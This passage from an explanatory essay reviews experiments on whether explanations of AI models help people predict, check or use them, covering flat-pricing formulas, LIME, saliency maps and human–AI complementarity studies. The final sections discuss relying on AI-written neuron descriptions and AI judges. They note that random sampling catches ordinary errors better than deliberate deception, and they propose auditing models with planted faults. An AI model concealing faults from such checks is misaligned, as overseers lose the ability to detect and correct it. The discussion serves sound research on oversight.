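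Many studies instead measure how much people trust a model. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. But more trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy.

### Pricing flats with an open formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether a linear model is transparent to ordinary users. Their model estimated what flats in one part of New York had sold for, in dollars:

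price = 350,000·(bathrooms) + 1,000·(square feet) − 260,000

The first model predicted a price of 840,000 dollars for a flat with one bathroom and 750 square feet, which had sold for 849,000. A second model used the same two inputs and six more, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. The two models were about equally accurate, and after rounding they gave the same predictions for nearly all the flats in the experiment.

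The researchers recruited 1,250 people online and divided them at random into five groups. Four groups had a model with two or eight inputs, and either saw its formula or didn't. The fifth had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat. After ten practice flats, for which they learned the real price, people with a model went through twelve more. For each one they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. These are the average errors and differences for the first ten of the twelve, in dollars:

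| Group | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Difference between own estimate and the model's | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, formula shown | 132,000 | 155,000 | 233,000 |
| Eight inputs, formula shown | 261,000 | 164,000 | 248,000 |
| Two inputs, formula hidden | 206,000 | 144,000 | 232,000 |
| Eight inputs, formula hidden | 239,000 | 151,000 | 234,000 |
| No model | – | – | 331,000 |

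People who saw the short formula were much better at predicting the model's output, but those who saw the long formula did worse than people who saw no formula.

Being able to predict the model's answers didn't help people use it. The model's average error was lower than any group's, so people would have done better to copy its answers. The answers of people who saw the short formula differed from the model's by about as much as those of people who used the eight-input model with its workings hidden.

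The last two flats tested whether people would notice a mistake. One was an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula prices it at about 1.5 million dollars, which is far too high, because it adds 350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the flat's size. The four groups' average estimates ranged from 1.25 to 1.48 million, and people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's figure. The other was a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with no model priced it most accurately, followed by people with a hidden model and then people who saw a formula.

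Three more experiments brought the total to 3,800 people. The results were much the same when 750 people estimated the flats' prices after these had been scaled down to a tenth of New York levels. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they heard about the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which reviews research on AI assistance for human raters, also reports that people rely less blindly on AI advice if they have to make a decision before seeing it.

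In the fourth experiment, half of the 800 people saw a warning when a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the formula did harm again without the warning, but with it there was no significant difference between people who saw the formula and people who didn't.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula overloaded people with information, so they paid less attention to the flat, though "overload" seems a strong word for three numbers. They also suspected that people who could guess the model's prediction had fixed on a number that was too high. Guessing can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment left it out and still found the effect. Perhaps seeing a sum that adds up also makes a price look justified, but these experiments weren't designed to test that.

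The common claim that linear models are transparent is therefore true only in a limited sense. People can learn to predict what a small one will output, but they need to know about flats to catch its mistakes. The researchers had used the weight of 350,000 to work out where the model would go wrong and invented a flat to match, yet seeing the same weight did not alert the participants. Caruana and colleagues found the asthma problem in a similar way, by examining a model for faults before anyone used it. A readable formula seems to help people who are checking a model more than people who are pricing one flat after another. But the participants were laypeople working on a single task, and estate agents might have done better.

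### Predicting a network from its explanations

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran simulation tests on two neural networks. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In one test, they studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the other test, they saw an input and the network's output, then predicted its output for an edited version of the input. The network was wrong on half of the cases, so students couldn't succeed by just giving the correct answer.

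Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted the network's output 71% of the time for the table and 63% for the reviews. LIME, which lists the most influential inputs, raised accuracy on the table by 11 percentage points. None of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped with the reviews, where the changes ranged from −2 to +4 points. Showing a similar example from the training data raised accuracy by 9.5 points when students predicted the effect of an edit. These were the only two clear gains among 20 comparisons, and chance would produce about one, so the evidence for either is weak. The study was also small, so it may have missed real effects.

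Two of the reviews show how an explanation can help or fail. The network classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" large positive weights and "sucks" a smaller negative one. The edited version kept the two positive words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers", so a reader could infer that the output would stay positive, and it did. The other review praised "a bittersweet film". LIME gave all five words it listed weights below 0.04, which suggested that no single change would matter much. Yet changing three of those words made the output negative, and only 7 of 13 responses predicted this.

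The students also rated how well each explanation showed the network's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no sign that higher ratings went with better predictions. An explanation that combined several methods was among the highest rated, but it had no clear effect on the students' accuracy.

For images, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger experiment, with 1,150 people recruited online. Each person saw five photographs with the network's answers, usually with a map of the important pixels, and then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without maps. They did this three times. One group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the picture and had nothing to do with the network, to check whether any map at all would make people pay more attention. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over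 the three rounds, for four of the six methods tested:

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Unrelated to the network | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Plain gradient | 66 | 85 | 60 |
| Integrated gradients | 71 | 83 | 59 |
| SmoothGrad | 74 | 85 | 56 |
| Grad-CAM | 82 | 83 | 54 |

The husky network relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and Grad-CAM's coarse maps made this easy to see. Gains of 20 points are large for so little training. The maps also helped laypeople predict how a network distinguished leaves they couldn't have classified themselves. No method helped with the foxes, where the network misclassified half the pictures shown.

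Colin and colleagues think this is because a map shows which part of an image the network responded to, but not which feature of that part mattered. Highlighting the snow behind a husky is enough to reveal the network's rule, but highlighting a fox's ear doesn't show whether the network responds to the ear's shape, size or colour. The two foxes also look alike in just the places that the maps highlight. Consistent with this explanation, the researchers found that maps were less useful when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more similar.

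They also scored each method's faithfulness by removing the pixels it ranked highest and measuring how far the network's score fell. The more faithful methods were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less useful. So improving a map's faithfulness score doesn't necessarily make it more helpful.

### When explanations improve decisions

Even when an explanation is useful, the AI's answer often helps more. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between categories. People did better with an AI that explained itself than with no help, but the explanations added little compared with the same kind of help without them. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true effect may be smaller still. The type of explanation made no significant difference,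 whether it scored the inputs, showed similar examples or described a change to the input that would alter the output. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of experiments with saliency maps, similarly found that the properties of the explanation had surprisingly little impact, while the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results.

Whether an explanation counts as helping depends on what the result is compared with. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and an AI 80%. If an explanation persuades the person always to follow the AI, their accuracy rises to 80%. That is better than working alone but no better than letting the AI decide, and the person catches none of its mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, the AI alone was right about 80% of the time. Written reasons combined with highlighted text improved people's accuracy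 modestly, but in most conditions people still did worse than the AI. Novices followed the AI more readily than experts did, which made them more accurate overall but worse at resisting its errors.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter standard, that a person and an AI together must do better than either would alone. It reanalyses 74 studies in which people working with AI fell short of that standard on average. In a typical study, people completed about 30 tasks in one session and were never told the right answers, so they couldn't find out when the AI's explanations were reliable.

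When studies gave explanations but didn't show people the right answers, people working with AI did about 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When studies gave both, they did about 0.3 better. The second figure is uncertain because it rests on 24 results, and its likely range is −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about them may explain the difference. Still, it is plausible that feedback helps people learn to use explanations, which suggests that many experiments have tested explanations under conditions in which people couldn't learn to use them. Feedback also has limits. In the flat experiments, people learned the real prices of the practice flats, but none of those flats had one bedroom and several bathrooms.

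The best evidence that explanations help comes from experiments on a different decision, whether to delegate a task to the AI. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts made predictions in their own field, with money at stake, and could delegate any of them. A randomly chosen group first received an explanation of how the AI generally reached its predictions. These experts became better at judging their own ability, so they delegated more often and to better effect. They could use the general explanation to compare the AI's strengths with their own, which may be easier than using an explanation of one output to judge whether that output is right.

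Explanations can lead people to trust an AI too little or too much. According to *Human-AI Complementarity*, explanations that contrast the AI's answer with an alternative reduce blind agreement but also make people reject more correct advice. Written explanations helped non-experts identify disinformation, but led them to trust the AI even when it was wrong.

Such findings are easy to overstate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested the effect of showing people an AI's top two answers. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, on questions it got wrong. The paper interprets the difference as a sign of over-reliance, but over-reliance should have lowered people's accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong, and their accuracy did not fall.

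### Who has to understand

All these experiments assume that a person reads the explanation. But nobody could read a description of every neuron in a large language model, and in the work by Tigges and colleagues, AI systems wrote the descriptions and an AI judge tested them. Earlier, *ALMANACS* (2023) replaced people with an automated predictor in a simulation test, which makes the test cheap enough to run on many methods. The predictor receives explanations of a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions and must predict the model's answers to new ones. The new questions differ systematically from the old, so matching them to familiar cases isn't enough.

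This is arguably all the understanding people need. Colin and colleagues hold that we understand a model's rules if we can use them to predict its output, and a description that allows accurate predictions meets that standard no matter who makes the predictions. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner say that someone understands a thing to the extent that they can roughly predict it without exact calculation, answer a broad range of questions about it and intervene on it. An engineer who can ask an AI system about any neuron, and then change that neuron to get the expected result, can do much of this without having read the other descriptions. Programmers similarly use compilers and libraries they have never inspected.

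However, prediction is weaker evidence of understanding in a machine than in a person. People can't run a neural network in their heads, so if they predict its output well, they must have grasped some simpler pattern. A computer can predict the output perfectly by running a copy of the network. Tigges and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the judge a description instead of the weights, so their test measures how much information the description contains. It doesn't measure what a person would do with that information, and in the flat experiments people accepted a bad price even though they had the exact formula.

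The more serious objection is that people come to depend on a second system that they haven't inspected. Having a third system inspect the second would only leave them depending on the third. Small errors can also add up. If an account of one answer draws on 50 descriptions, and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%. If the system that checks a description makes the same mistaken association as the system that wrote it, it will confirm the error. *ALMANACS* also points out that if a model usually answers correctly, an "explanation" that merely argues for the correct answer will help someone predict the model without describing how the model works.

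People can check a random sample of the second system's work instead of examining its internals, which is how they come to rely on most instruments. But a sample, like tests on randomly chosen conversations, can only put an upper bound on the error rate. A sample from a million neuron descriptions would probably miss a handful that concealed something important. Sampling is therefore much better at catching ordinary mistakes than deliberate deception.

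In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) accept that it may sometimes be right to hand oversight to a machine that doesn't tire or lose concentration. They argue that people should keep a central role anyway, because only people can bear moral responsibility and because human judgement can't be reduced to rules. If it could, they say, developers would probably have programmed it into the machines already. This second reason is weak against neural networks, which learn much that nobody could write down as rules, but the point about responsibility doesn't depend on it.

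One of their examples also shows that a person can catch a mistake without understanding the system that made it. An opaque program flags someone as a threat, and a guard looks at the video and sees that the person is unarmed. This works because the guard can see the relevant facts directly. A person can similarly check a neuron description by changing the neuron and watching what the model does, but only for a few neurons, not a million. It would be more informative to give auditors AI-written descriptions of a model with planted faults, and count how many faults they find and how many false descriptions they accept.
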